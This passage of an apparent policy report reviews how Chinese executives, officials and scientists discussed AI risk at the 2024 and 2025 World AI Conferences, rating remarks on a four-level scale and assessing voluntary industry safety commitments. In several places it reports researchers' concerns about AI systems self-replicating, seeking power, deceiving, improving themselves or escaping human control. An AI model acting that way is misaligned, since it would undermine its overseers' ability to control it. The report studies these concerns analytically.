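Premier Li Qiang opened both conferences, and his speeches gave executives more phrases to borrow. His 2024 speech is level 1. He said that AI faced new challenges in "law, security, employment and moral ethics", according to the readout from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, which describes no actual harm. Li then made three suggestions: work together on innovation, help developing countries catch up, and coordinate the rules so that AI stays "safe, reliable, and controllable". Several of the details were about trade.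 He wanted data to flow across borders, equipment to trade freely and supply chains to stay stable, at a time when Chinese companies were struggling to buy advanced American chips.

The 2025 speech was similar but firmer about human control. In the words of CGTN's *Premier Li Qiang* (2025), Li said that however the technology changes, it must remain "a tool to be harnessed and controlled by humans". He had gone a little further at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2024, where he called human control over AI a red line (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025)).

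Li said that humans must stay in charge of AI. In the published accounts, he did not describe how people might lose control of it or suggest that any system was close to escaping their control. His statement is therefore at level 1, although it sounds like a warning about loss of control. A founder who only repeats it is also at level 1.

The press accounts that put the 2025 speech at level 2 differ over which problems Li named. Besides hallucinations (when a model makes things up) and deepfakes, China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) lists "AI proliferation", which could mean the spread of dangerous abilities or just the spread of AI products. Bloomberg's *China Premier Warns of AI 'Monopoly' as US Effort Quickens* (2025) instead mentions widespread job losses and economic upheaval. The official readout, translated by Geopolitechs, refers only to "risks and challenges",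 which is level 1. An executive in the hall would have heard more than people who read about the speech later.

Li also warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and he mentioned a shortage of AI chips and limits on the exchange of talent (Sobhan (2025), in *China calls for global 'consensus' on AI regulation*). China's science minister, Yin Hejun, made much the same point at a ministers' meeting during the conference, describing technological monopolies and unequal access as major challenges. The four-level scale does not cover this complaint, which is about people being denied AI rather than harm that AI does. This risk is a very comfortable one for a Chinese executive to discuss, because the blame falls mostly on the United States and the complaint does not make customers think worse of the company's products.

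Li's main announcement in 2025 was a proposal for a world AI cooperation organisation, tentatively based in Shanghai. Concordia AI noted that the government gave few details and no timeline. Its three goals, as published by official media, were to deepen cooperation on innovation, promote inclusive development and coordinate governance. These goals repeat the three suggestions from Li's 2024 speech almost word for word and add nothing about danger. The organisation was established in Shanghai in July 2026, according to *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

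### What the texts require of companies

Neither text places a legal duty on any company. Both use diplomatic language ("we agree", "we encourage", "we need to") and have no deadlines, penalties or list of signatories. The Declaration encourages "timely and agile self-discipline norms for the industry", meaning rules that companies would write for themselves. The Action Plan encourages AI companies from different countries to talk, learn from each other's work and cooperate on ethics and safety.

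It is not entirely clear who "we" refers to in the Declaration. The Foreign Ministry wrote that the conference issued it. China Daily's *China urges consensus on global AI governance* (2024) said that "the event" adopted it, while the newspaper's *Shanghai sees moves to make AI benefit all* (2024) said that the city released it. No account describes a vote, and neither the Declaration nor the Action Plan commits the companies at the conference to anything.

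Concordia AI raised a similar doubt about the Action Plan, which came out under the conference's name rather than directly from the central government. Nobody had publicly identified a government body that would carry it out. The central government did adopt the plan as a diplomatic document. The Foreign Ministry published the text on the day of its release, and four days later China's ambassador to the UN asked the Secretary-General to circulate it to all member states as a General Assembly document (Fu (2025), in *Carta de fecha 30 de julio de 2025 dirigida al Secretario General*). Circulating a text this way informs other governments about it but does not give it legal force. A year later, a Foreign Ministry official, Sun Xiaobo, said that China had "advanced the implementation" of the plan. The ministry's summary of his remarks, *Coordinator for AI Affairs of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs*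 (2026), gives no examples.

Companies' legal obligations come from other rules. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI explains that China has binding regulations on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI, and that the internet regulator leads most of them, with the aim of protecting social stability and data security (Ng, in *AI Policy in China*). Under the generative AI rules, a developer must test its model against a bank of questions and give regulators access before launch. Provincial and national authorities must both approve it. By the end of 2024, developers had registered 302 systems this way.

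The tests cover problems such as banned political content and discrimination. Ng points out that regulators could add checks for help with biological weapons if they became worried about it. Until they do, executives have a strong commercial reason to talk about content and data, because problems there can delay a product, and much less reason to talk about machines escaping control. A national AI law might change this, but its timing was still uncertain at the start of 2025.

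### Stronger signals from outside the conference

The most authoritative statement on AI safety in this period came from the Communist Party. Its Central Committee holds a Third Plenum roughly every five years to set domestic priorities, and the 2024 meeting opened on 15 July, eleven days after Li's speech in Shanghai. On 18 July the Committee adopted its *Resolution on Further Deepening Reform Comprehensively to Advance Chinese Modernization* (2024), which called for "instituting oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI", in the official English translation.

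The word "safety" was a change from some earlier documents, in which official translators had used "security". BNN Bloomberg's *Highlights of China CPC Third Plenum's Resolution on Reforms* (2024) still translated the same passage as an "AI security supervision system". The official study materials, which Xi co-edited, are a better guide to what the party meant. They treat AI safety as a matter of public safety and national security, alongside biological security and natural disasters, and say that safety must not be sacrificed for development. Ng calls the plenum's line one of the strongest public signals that China's top leaders are concerned about AI safety. China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) also took it as proof that the subject had moved rapidly up the party's agenda.

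However, the resolution is brief. The first official to explain it in detail was Zhuang Rongwen, head of the internet regulator, which decides whether a company may launch its chatbot. On 12 August he told Xinhua that China would develop standards for safety testing and emergency response. His examples of misuse were all familiar level 2 risks: leaks of personal information, fake information and violations of intellectual property (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*).

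TC260, the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards, addressed more extreme dangers. In February 2024, five months before the Declaration, it published a technical document on testing generative AI. According to Ng, the document advised companies to pay attention to long-term risks such as deception, self-replication and help with biological or chemical weapons. It included no concrete tests for these risks, and the first draft of the national standard based on it, released in May, omitted them. In September the committee published a broader framework on AI safety that discussed biological misuse and loss of control.

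These documents make it harder to credit the conference for what executives said. A company head who mentioned loss of control in July 2024 could already cite a state committee's guidance, though it was obscure and its next version had just omitted the relevant passage. By July 2025 executives could cite much more, including the plenum's resolution and the September framework, neither of which came from WAIC.

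Senior officials had also begun to describe AI risk more vividly abroad. At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI safety measures to the brakes on a car. He called disorderly competition over AI a "gray rhino", a term for a likely and serious danger that people fail to act on, and said governments should learn from how the UN had handled nuclear security. That month, TC260 published a draft list of standards it might write next, including ones on loss of control and the use of AI in cyberattacks. Chinese companies often help write technical standards, so an executive could have raised either danger at the 2025 conference just by describing the committee's plans.

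## What did Chinese company heads say in 2024?

The 2024 conference opened on 4 July with Premier Li Qiang on stage. Its title included the word "governance" for the first time. Concordia AI counted 15 forums on safety or governance out of 107, up from ten out of 133 the year before, so their share almost doubled.

Chinese company heads seem to have been less prominent on the main stage than in 2023, when the founders of SenseTime, Horizon Robotics and Moonshot all took part in the opening ceremony. Xinmin Evening News gave most of a page to the 2024 opening plenary and featured several scientists, a governance scholar and Stephen Schwarzman of the American investment firm Blackstone, but nobody speaking for a Chinese technology company. The company heads appeared mostly at the main forum on industry, at roundtables and at their own product launches. This explains some of what follows, since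 speakers at an industry forum naturally talk about industry.

| Speaker | Position | Stage | Main subject | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li Yanhong (Robin Li) | Founder, chair and chief executive, Baidu | Main forum on industry | Commercial | 0 |
| Jing Xiandong (Eric Jing) | Chair and chief executive, Ant Group | Industry discussion | Commercial | 0 |
| Zhang Ping'an | Chief executive, Huawei Cloud | Industry discussion | Commercial | 0 |
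| Zhang Peng | Chief executive, Zhipu AI | Roundtable | Commercial | 0 |
| Yan Junjie | Founder and chief executive, MiniMax | Roundtable; another opening-day remark | Commercial, copyright | 2 |
| Xu Li | Chair and chief executive, SenseTime | SenseTime's own forum | Commercial | 0 |
| Zhang Wang | Vice-president, SenseTime | Not reported | Governance | 1 |
| Jiang Jie | Vice-president, Tencent | Not reported | Commercial | 0 |
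| Xu Peng | Vice-president, Ant Group | Product launch | AGI | 0 |
| Jiang Daxin | Founder and chief executive, StepFun | Unconfirmed | AGI | 0 |

None of these executives accepted a limit on their own firm in their reported remarks. Alibaba and iFlytek are missing from the table because China Securities Journal listed their models among the exhibits but reported no speech by either company's chief. Wang Jian, who founded Alibaba's cloud business, did speak, but he counts here as a scientist because Wen Hui Bao introduced him as a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering and the director of Zhejiang Lab, a research institute, before mentioning Alibaba.

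### Applications, prices and computing power

Robin Li's speech got the most attention of any by a Chinese executive. He told the industry to compete on applications instead of models, and said that a foundation model without applications was worthless. He said the "war of a hundred models" had helped China catch up with the world's best systems but had wasted a lot of computing power. *Baidu CEO slams China's 'War of a Hundred Models' as resource-wasting* (Chen, 2024) quotes him as saying "Shocking announcements today, epic updates tomorrow" and reports that he asked where the practical uses were.

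Li's own example was a courier company whose customers could use Baidu's model to send a parcel by uploading a picture or typing a sentence. This cut the average order time from more than three minutes to 19 seconds. Liu Jia (2024), in *Use of Large Language Models Is More Important Than Tech*, adds that AI was writing about 30 percent of Baidu's new code. Li also argued that closed models, which a company keeps to itself, perform better than open ones of the same size and cost less to run. Baidu was selling a closed model, so his argument was partly promotional.

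Li criticised his industry in this speech, which executives at WAIC seldom do, but the harm he named was wasted money and computing power. Four press accounts of the speech mention no danger from AI itself, so he probably said little or nothing about risk, and his level 0 is more certain than most.

He was most hopeful about agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. He expected more than a million of them, in fields including healthcare, finance and transport. Eric Jing of Ant Group was also promoting agents, in response to three weaknesses that companies had found in general-purpose models: they lacked specialist knowledge, handled complex decisions badly, and could hold a conversation but not work well with others. Ant's answer was to give agents a store of professional knowledge and a method of reasoning copied from human experts. A bad decision by a financial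 agent could cost someone their savings, but in his reported remarks Jing treated the weaknesses as obstacles to selling the product.

Other executives disagreed about where AI computing should take place. Zhang Ping'an of Huawei Cloud wanted to move it off phones and other devices and into data centres, where China could use its strengths in fibre-optic cable, 5G and renewable energy. Meng Pu, the China chair of the American chip company Qualcomm, wanted to move more of it onto devices. Each man was recommending what his company sold. Jiang Jie of Tencent said customers would draw on future models as needed, like water and electricity (China Daily's *Multimodal LLMs pursuing AGI now* (2024)).

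On the first day of the conference, Zhang Peng of Zhipu and Yan Junjie of MiniMax spoke at a roundtable on the business of large models. Zhang called the price war between Chinese developers abnormal and said it would not last (Wallstreetcn's *Zhang Peng, CEO of Zhipu AI* (2024)). Yan welcomed it because he thought lower prices would bring in more users.

Yan was also unusually frank about quality. He said Chinese models got 60 to 70 percent of tasks wrong, compared with 30 to 40 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4, and he wanted to bring the error rate below ten percent within a year. In TMTPost's *"Killer AI Apps" Expected in Three Years, Says Founder of MiniMax* (2024), he listed better "alignment" as one way to do it. Safety researchers use that word for making a system pursue the goals its developers intend, even when it becomes very capable. Yan saw it as a way to reduce mistakes, which worried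 him because they put users off. Tang Daosheng of Tencent had gone further in 2023, saying wrong answers could mislead the public.

SenseTime's 2023 forum ended with half an hour on ethics. The agenda SenseTime published for its forum on 5 July 2024 had no ethics session, although the conference put governance in its title that year. Xu Li and his co-founder Wang Xiaogang had 40 minutes to present a new model, SenseNova 5.5, which could talk with users about what a camera showed. The programme ended with a panel on building a "new AI ecosystem".

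Xu said AI was still far from its "super moment" because it had not yet deeply changed most businesses (Liu Baodan, 2024, *SenseTime wants to create "Super Moment"*). He worried that AI might have too little effect.

### AGI as a selling point

Several executives talked about AGI, generally to explain why their latest product mattered. Xu Peng of Ant Group presented a model that could work directly with sound, video, pictures and text. He called this approach the "right path to achieving artificial general intelligence" because it would let models interact as people do.

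Jiang Daxin of StepFun, a Shanghai start-up, made a similar case when his company released three models around the time of the conference. Pandaily's *StepFun Releases Three Large Models of the Step Series* quotes him as saying that a trillion parameters, the adjustable values inside a model, were the "basic threshold" for AGI. He promised to keep making models bigger and stronger. He may not have made these remarks on a WAIC stage, so they are weaker evidence about the conference than the others.

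Zhang Peng did not use the term in his reported remarks, but his idea was the most ambitious. He said that large models were bringing a new, human-like ability and would let machines think, whereas earlier technology had only made them better tools. He said models would have to use several senses to solve problems, as people do. In his reported remarks, Zhang did not discuss who would control such machines, which is a harder question if they are more than tools.

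These speakers were more willing to talk about AGI than most of the 2023 speakers, who had thought it too early, but they named no dangers from it. That omission is more surprising from a founder who expects machines to think like people than from someone speaking about parcel deliveries.

### What the executives did say about risk

Zhang Wang, who chaired SenseTime's ethics and governance committee, is the only sitting executive in the table whose reported remarks were mainly about governance. In China Daily's *AI conference points to China's large role* (2024), he compared governance to a car's steering wheel and brakes, saying it could guide research in the right direction and "stop AI innovation from going the wrong way in a timely manner". He added that governance should adapt as the technology changed.

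Most of this closely matches the Shanghai Declaration. Zhang's remark about innovation "going the wrong way" resembles the Declaration's "misuse, abuse or malicious use", and his call for timely action and rules that keep up with technology resembles its "timely and agile self-discipline norms for the industry". He added no risk to the Declaration's list and was less specific than the Declaration, which mentions hacking, disinformation and terrorists. "The wrong way" could mean anything from a chatbot that insults the government to a machine that nobody can switch off, so the remark belongs at level 1.

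The only new element in Zhang's remark is the brakes, which imply stopping work on a dangerous system. The Declaration has no provision for that. But Zhang did not say what would make SenseTime use the brakes or who would decide, so the remark does not get the separate mark for accepting a limit. He does deserve some credit for using the image six months before Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang did at Davos.

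One executive, Yan Junjie, named a risk that is missing from the Declaration. Zhu (2024) reports in *Call for international cooperation in growth and governance of AI* that Yan said on the opening day that compliance issues such as copyright would matter more as AI companies gained users. Developers train models on other people's writing and pictures, and the models can produce something very similar. That is a specific present harm, so the remark is level 2, although Zhu gives it only one sentence and Yan may have been thinking mainly of lawsuits against companies like his. The remark also shows that an executive could mention a problem without relying on an official text, at least when it was an ordinary legal problem.

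### Zhou Bowen's 45-degree law

Zhou Bowen, the director of the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, gave the fullest speech about risk at the opening plenary. Almost all of Xinmin Evening News's long account of it is about safety. He began with the dangers that worry the public most, such as data leaks, fake information, bias and lost jobs, and then mentioned films in which people lose control of AI. He said these risks were mostly still potential, but that the first signs of them had appeared. He also cited the open letter of May 2023 in which hundreds of scientists and public figures compared AI risk to pandemics and nuclear war. This puts the speech at level 3.

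Zhou blamed the problem on an imbalance between AI's capability and its safety. He showed a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical one. He said capability was growing exponentially, while safety work was scattered and usually came after a system had been built. Safety research also had fewer skilled people, less computing power and weaker commercial backing. China Daily quotes him as saying that only 1 percent of investment went to safety.

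Zhou proposed the "AI-45° law", under which safety and capability should rise together over the long run, along a line at roughly 45 degrees. He accepted short-term departures, but argued that staying below the line for long would leave systems unsafe, while staying above it for long would mean too much caution and hold back research and industry. The next day, his colleague Wang Yingchun described the law as a ratio of about one to one.

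The law is hard to apply because the angle depends on how each axis is measured. Suppose a new model's score on a test of ability rises from 50 to 70, and the share of harmful requests it refuses rises from 80 to 90 percent. Safety has gained ten points and capability twenty, which gives a line of about 27 degrees, well below the target. But the share of harmful requests the model fails to refuse has halved, from 20 to 10 percent. Someone who counted that as doubling its safety could compare it with the 40 percent gain in ability and put the line at about 68 degrees, above the target. Zhou's account does not specify which measures to use or require developers to stop when safety falls behind, so the law works better as an argument for spending more on safety than as a rule.

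He was more precise about the research he wanted, which he arranged as a "ladder" in tribute to Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on cause and effect:

- At the first stage, developers train a system to follow human preferences, which is the most common method today.
- At the second, researchers intervene inside the system to find out what causes its behaviour.
- At the third, the system examines the likely effects of its own actions, including what would have happened if it had acted differently.

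Zhou said most current work was at the first stage and some was trying the second. He wanted systems that put safety first without giving up performance. The Declaration puts development first, which Lu Chuanying of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies called rare among AI initiatives (Jin and Qian (2024), in *Shanghai to Promote Safe AI Development, Become Leading Hub*).

Zhou warned about AGI at the conference, but he also promoted it there. At the main forum on science, he proposed reaching AGI by combining broad ability with expert skill. Huanqiu, which identified him as the laboratory's director and the founder of a company called Xianyuan, reported that he wanted models to outperform 90 percent of professionals. He said one advantage of such models was that they could start improving themselves sooner. Some safety researchers regard self-improvement as one of the most dangerous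 things an AI system could do.

Andrew Yao, the Turing Award winner, also went further than he had in 2023, when his reported remarks were about training robots and how distant AGI was. At the 2024 plenary, he described three kinds of risk: much larger versions of the internet's existing problems, social upheaval such as unemployment, and a threat to human existence. He said scientists cared most about the first and third. Elsewhere at the conference, he called for AGI that is "provably safe".

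Yao probably didn't form these views because of the premier's visit, since he had already joined foreign scientists in a dialogue on AI safety in Britain in October 2023. The change at WAIC may mostly have been in the topic the organisers gave him. His panel's subject was AI as a double-edged sword, though another Turing Award winner on the panel, Raj Reddy, preferred to talk about making every worker ten times more productive.

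Some of the other warnings were vaguer. Wen Hui Bao (2024) mentioned preventing "extreme risks" when it introduced an opening-day forum on governing advanced AI, but the first expert it quoted, Guo Yike of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, spoke about data security and compared countries' laws.

### Concordia AI's forum

The most detailed discussion of severe risks, including loss of control, took place on 5 July at the Frontier AI Safety and Governance Forum, which Concordia AI hosted as part of the conference. Zhuang Mudi, a deputy secretary-general of the Shanghai government, opened the forum and referred to the Bletchley Declaration, a 2023 international statement on AI risk that China had signed.

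Gao Wen, who runs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, discussed a wide range of risks from AGI, including deliberate misuse. Yang Yaodong of Peking University worried that future systems might copy and improve themselves. Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley wanted early detection of agents that start seeking power as a step towards some other goal. Zhang Zhuosheng of Shanghai Jiao Tong University wanted ways to detect harmful behaviour from inside an agent's model. The researchers on that panel agreed that existing methods could not guarantee a model's safety. Robin Li and Eric Jing had promoted agents at the same conference, and neither is reported to have mentioned any of these problems.

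Qiao Yu of the Shanghai AI Laboratory presented his laboratory's safety tests. He had complained in 2023 that the industry was using models it didn't understand, and he still thought researchers knew too little about the risks. Wei Kai described a set of tests from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-affiliated think tank, that checks whether models cross certain "red lines".

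The speaker closest in background to the company heads was Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu who now leads Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR). He warned of loss of control, misuse, the dangers of AI in robots and other machines, and existential risk from AGI. He proposed five measures, including labels on AI-generated content, stricter rules for more powerful systems and clear red lines. He also wanted 10 percent of AI research and development to go to safety. Ji Weidong, a legal scholar at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, suggested one third. If Zhou's figure of 1 percent was roughly right, either proposal would have required companies to change their budgets considerably.

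An undated statement of Zhang's views from Tsinghua AIR, written after March 2024, is tougher on developers. It applies the 10 percent to companies that build the most advanced models as well as to public funders. It also calls for compulsory registration of systems above a certain level of ability, including open copies, and the immediate shutdown of any system that crosses a red line. The statement is not a transcript of his WAIC speech, so he may not have said all of this in Shanghai.

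Concordia AI names no sitting officer of a Chinese company among the speakers in its account. It does not say whether the organisers invited any, so the absence could reflect the guest list as much as the companies' reluctance. Zhang knew the industry as well as almost anyone on the industry stage, and he spoke at the same state-hosted conference, but he had no product to sell there and no chatbot awaiting regulatory approval. He had also signed international statements on extreme AI risk in October 2023 and March 2024, before the conference. His example suggests that executives' jobs limited what they said about risk more than the setting did, but the evidence is thin because he is only one person and already held strong views.

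## What did Chinese company heads say and sign in 2025?

As far as the record shows, Chinese companies put more about AI risk in writing in 2025 than their leaders said on stage. Yan Junjie of MiniMax and Xu Li of SenseTime gave keynotes at the Main Forum on 26 July, and neither mentioned catastrophic misuse or loss of control. That afternoon, several state institutions reissued safety commitments that 17 companies had signed the previous December. In the days before the conference, a StepFun co-founder had signed a statement warning that AI may escape human control.

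| Speaker | Position | Stage | Main subject | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan Junjie | Founder and chief executive, MiniMax | Main Forum | AGI, prices, monopoly | 0 |
| Xu Li | Chair and chief executive, SenseTime | Main Forum | Training data, simulated driving | 2 |
| Han Xinyi | Chief executive, Ant Group | Pudong industry event | Consumer services | 0 |
| Luo Jianlan | Chief scientist, AgiBot | Not reported | Robots | 2 |
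| Yao Maoqing | Partner and division president, AgiBot | Product launch | Robots | 0 |
| Jaden Xie | Co-founder, AIsphere | Press interview | Video generation | 0 |

In their reported remarks, none of these people accepted a limit on their own firm. The table leaves out the heads of Zhipu, StepFun, Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba, the robot maker Unitree and the security company 360, though some of these leaders may have spoken about risk that week.

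DeepSeek was by then probably the best-known AI company in China. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia's share price had plunged early in the year after DeepSeek's free chatbot drew attention. Yet Concordia AI's long recap of the conference does not mention DeepSeek, and *WAIC2025：AI加速重构产业生态* (宋 and 陈, 2025) mentions no one from the company in its account of the Main Forum. DeepSeek may still have sent staff who gave no speech.

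### Yan Junjie on who will own AGI

Yan called his keynote "Everyone's AI". According to the English transcript from MiniMax (2025), he said AGI would become a reality and "must serve the many, not the few". He also said that no company would achieve it alone, because users would help build it, and that it should belong to everyone. He did not say what AGI would be able to do or how people would keep it under control.

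He worried about whether one company might monopolise AI, but gave three reasons for thinking that none would. First, developers train their models for different goals, such as reliability, emotional intelligence or imagination, so several kinds of model will coexist. Second, advanced products increasingly combine several specialised models, which makes it harder for any one of them to dominate. Third, open-source models are catching up with closed ones.

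Yan called the different goals "alignment objectives". In 2024 he had described alignment as a way to reduce mistakes. His new usage is closer to that of safety researchers, but he assumed that a model ends up with the goals its developers choose, which those researchers worry might not happen.

He also expected AI to stay affordable. He said models had hardly grown in a year and a half because users give up on slow ones. Developers were spending much of their extra computing power on experiments, where good ideas matter as well as money, which was narrowing the gap between richer and poorer companies. The cost of running a leading model had fallen about tenfold in a year and might fall tenfold again within a year or two. Total use of computing power would still grow, because one task for an AI agent can involve millions of tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), compared with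 a few thousand for a chatbot conversation a year earlier.

Yan's argument against monopoly is plausible, and it is convenient for a start-up that competes with much larger firms. It also fits Premier Li Qiang's complaint that morning about an "exclusive game". But having many developers does not make any of their systems safer, and the disorderly competition that Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang had warned about in January can tempt them to skimp on safety. The four-level scale does not cover monopoly, so Yan's speech is level 0. That rating is more certain than most because the transcript was published.

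Yan was enthusiastic about AI that helps improve itself, and he saw no limit to AI's progress. He said that AI doesn't share people's limits on how fast they can learn and work, and that better models help build still better ones. AI already generated or supported more than 70 percent of MiniMax's code and 90 percent of its data analysis.

At the same forum, the computer scientist Zheng Nanning warned that AI in charge of its own training could develop beyond what people can predict or control. Yan was describing a much milder form of self-improvement, since MiniMax's engineers were presumably still directing the work. Still, he presented the trend purely as a gain, while Zheng saw a danger in it.

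Yan did not mention misuse of his own products either. He said users had made more than 300 million videos in six months with Hailuo, MiniMax's video generator, and that it could produce in a day an animation that used to take weeks. The same ability makes it easier to produce deepfakes, which Li had reportedly raised that morning. Yan named no harms in 2025, though he had at least mentioned copyright a year earlier, on a less prominent stage.

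### Xu Li's collisions

Xu Li's speech was about where AI will get its training data. In the transcript, SenseTime's *A Decade of AI Evolution* (2025), he compares two earlier sources by how long one person would take to produce them. Labelling the 14 million images behind a famous advance in 2012 would take about ten years, while writing the text used to train GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, would take about 100,000 years. Xu thought the larger supply of text helped explain why language models can do so many different things, but he expected it to run out by 2027 or 2028.

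He wanted machines to learn from the physical world next, as people do. To show why, he described a 1963 experiment in which two connected kittens saw the same things but only one could move freely. That kitten learned much faster. Sending robots and cars out to explore is expensive, so SenseTime was launching KaiWu, a system that generates realistic driving videos for training.

The only relevant danger Xu mentioned was a traffic accident. He said that when a driverless car tries to squeeze into another lane, too much caution wastes time and too much aggression raises the risk of a collision. Two such cars might even keep trying to outdo each other. Real recordings of these moments are rare, he said, and KaiWu could supply artificial ones. A collision is a specific harm, so the remark barely qualifies as level 2. Like Tencent's Tang Daosheng in 2023, Xu named a danger that his product was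 supposed to reduce.

He also said current models could already do some "recursive self-learning", and that it was worth finding out whether AI could teach itself more. Two of the company heads on the Main Forum stage spoke favorably about self-improvement on the same day Zheng warned about it.

SenseTime held its own forum the next morning. SenseTime's agenda, *Forum Introduction* (2025), lists Zhang Wang, chair of the company's ethics and governance committee, only at a signing ceremony with an Indonesian vice minister. Unlike the 2023 programme, it has no session on ethics or safety. It also lists Zhipu's president, Wang Shaolan, and StepFun's chief scientist, Zhang Xiangyu, for a roundtable on how large models were developing, and a Huawei vice-president for another signing. The agenda does not record what any of them said.

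### Ant Group and the robot makers

Sixth Tone's *As AI Booms, China Proposes Global Governance Body for Ethical Oversight* quotes Han Xinyi, the chief executive of Ant Group, on making AI services professional, personalised and automated in health care, finance and daily life. Just before turning to Han, the article reports that industry leaders wanted developers to put safety first as AI enters "sensitive areas". That warning is the reporter's summary, though readers could easily attribute it to Han.

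Han's remarks are level 0. He did say that AI development "still faces multiple challenges", but he added that combining several technologies would raise AI's baseline, which suggests that he meant weak performance more than danger. GMT8 Press' *Ant Group CEO Han Xinyi* (2025) places the remarks at an event promoting the AI industry in Pudong, a district of Shanghai. The same report lists security and identity checks among the technologies that Ant was promoting.

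Ant had good reason to think about sensitive uses, since a wrong answer from its health app, AQ, could lead someone to put off seeing a doctor. AQ was one of the exhibition's featured products and had served more than 100 million people, according to Huanqiu's *蚂蚁集团亮相WAIC2025* (2025). Visitors could ask why they felt tired, or upload medical check-up results, and immediately get a suggested diagnosis.

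Ant did more about safety than its chief executive said. City News Service's *Open-source safety initiatives unveiled as AI agents enter everyday business* (2025) reported that China's state-affiliated CAICT launched an initiative on the safety of open-source models on 28 July, whose partners included Ant, the British Standards Institution and the UN's industrial development agency. Ant had also brought a platform for testing AI models to the 2023 conference.

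The most direct comment on machines acting by themselves came from AgiBot, a Shanghai robot maker. In TMTPost's *AgiBot Unveils World Model Platform and Eyes Global Expansion at WAIC 2025* (2025), AgiBot's chief scientist, Luo Jianlan, stressed safety and blamed some widely publicised robot malfunctions on poor engineering rather than the robots' autonomy. This comment is level 2 because a malfunctioning robot is a present harm, but Luo was also distancing AgiBot from the machines that had failed. Luo may well have been right about those incidents, but failures caused by poor engineering are weak evidence of what much more capable robots might do.

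### The seven company commitments

The safety commitments began with the China AI Industry Alliance, an industry body whose secretariat is CAICT. Seventeen companies signed the first version, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). They included Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, Zhipu, DeepSeek, SenseTime, Ant, iFlytek, 360 and MiniMax (listed under its legal name, Shanghai Xiyu). On 26 July 2025, CAICT presented a revised version at the plenary session on development and safety, which the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) organised.

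The first five commitments kept their substance. The sixth changed and the seventh was new.

| Commitment | What a company promises to do |
|---|---|
| 1. Management | Put someone in charge of AI safety, set up a team, choose its own risk baselines and manage risk from development to deployment |
| 2. Testing | Have specialists try to make a model misbehave before each release or update, and test large models in fields such as medicine, finance and law |
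| 3. Data | Watch for tampering with training data, encrypt business data and restrict access to it |
| 4. Infrastructure | Monitor hardware and software, look for weaknesses by simulating attacks, and plan for emergencies |
| 5. Transparency | Tell the public what a model can do, where it falls short and what risks it may carry |
| 6. Frontier risk | In 2024: study bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots. In 2025: study and prevent the abuse of AI in frontier fields and high-risk situations |
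| 7. International exchange (new) | Join global discussions, share ways to assess and reduce risk, and support public education and training |

Concordia AI thought the new sixth commitment put slightly more emphasis on frontier safety, but noted that it no longer mentioned agents or robots and did not define frontier risks. Adding prevention is an improvement, since the first version promised only research. But the revision also dropped "uncontrollable elements", the phrase closest in meaning to loss of control. The new wording covers "abuse", which means a person using AI to do harm, but not a system that misbehaves by itself.

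The drafters could have been more specific without going beyond what Chinese institutions were already saying. CAICT's head, Yu Xiaohui, told the same plenary that advanced AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) notes that CnAISDA's founding document proposes early warning thresholds for systems that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks". The companies' text doesn't mention weapons or threats to human existence, so its frontier clause belongs at level 1, even though other commitments name specific problems such as data tampering. The first version's introduction refers to "unpredictable risks and complicated challenges", a phrase taken from Xi Jinping's 2023 Initiative.

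Yu presented the new version with representatives of Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and another state research institute, according to a CAICT statement reposted by the Chinese cybersecurity site Secrss (2025). The companies did not release it themselves, and the statement names no company head. MiniMax and SenseTime had both signed the original, but neither Yan nor Xu cited it in their keynotes that day. Doing so would have carried almost no political risk, so fear of the hosts does not explain the omission very well. Perhaps they thought the commitments would bore an audience that had come to hear about products, or that promises about safety would draw attention to danger.

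### What a company must do, and who checks

The commitments are voluntary. Their text calls them industry self-regulation and sets no deadlines or penalties. Each company chooses its own risk baselines, which have to be "realistic". The second commitment requires testing before release but does not require a model to pass. A company could find a serious danger, record it, release the model anyway and still claim to have done the testing it promised, so signing does not earn the separate mark for accepting a limit.

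CAICT does most of the checking. It said it would work with the companies through disclosure, testing and verification, and the signatories accept "the oversight of all stakeholders". CAICT tests AI systems and advises the government, so companies have some reason to stay on good terms with it. But Yu is also secretary-general of the alliance that created the commitments, which gives him a reason to want them to look successful. CnAISDA would struggle to do the checking instead because, according to AI Frontiers, it had no dedicated staff or budget of its own in 2025.

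In March 2025 CAICT began collecting examples of how companies were carrying out the original six commitments. By July a new website had summaries of 43 common practices. Concordia AI said these were fairly generic and gave little insight into what individual companies were doing. Outsiders therefore had some evidence that the companies had answered CAICT's questions, but little evidence of, for example, how thoroughly Baidu had tested a particular model or whether a bad result had ever delayed a release.

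The website also listed five new signatories, which would bring the total to 22: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the telecoms company ZTE, and the security firms Sangfor and Qi An-Xin. None of the five is known mainly for developing large models, although Honor released a small open-source one at the conference. The additions broaden support for the commitments but bring in few developers whose systems might pose severe risks. StepFun and Moonshot AI, which build large models, were not among the original 17 signatories or the five new ones.

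It is unclear whether DeepSeek backed the revised version. AI Frontiers wrote that the company was conspicuously absent from the second round, but Concordia AI describes the five newcomers as joining the original 17, which included DeepSeek. Both accounts could be right if the website kept the old signatures and DeepSeek did not separately endorse the new text. CAICT may also not yet have asked the original companies to sign again. There is no evidence that DeepSeek refused, though a refusal would be worrying.

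### The record on the Seoul commitments

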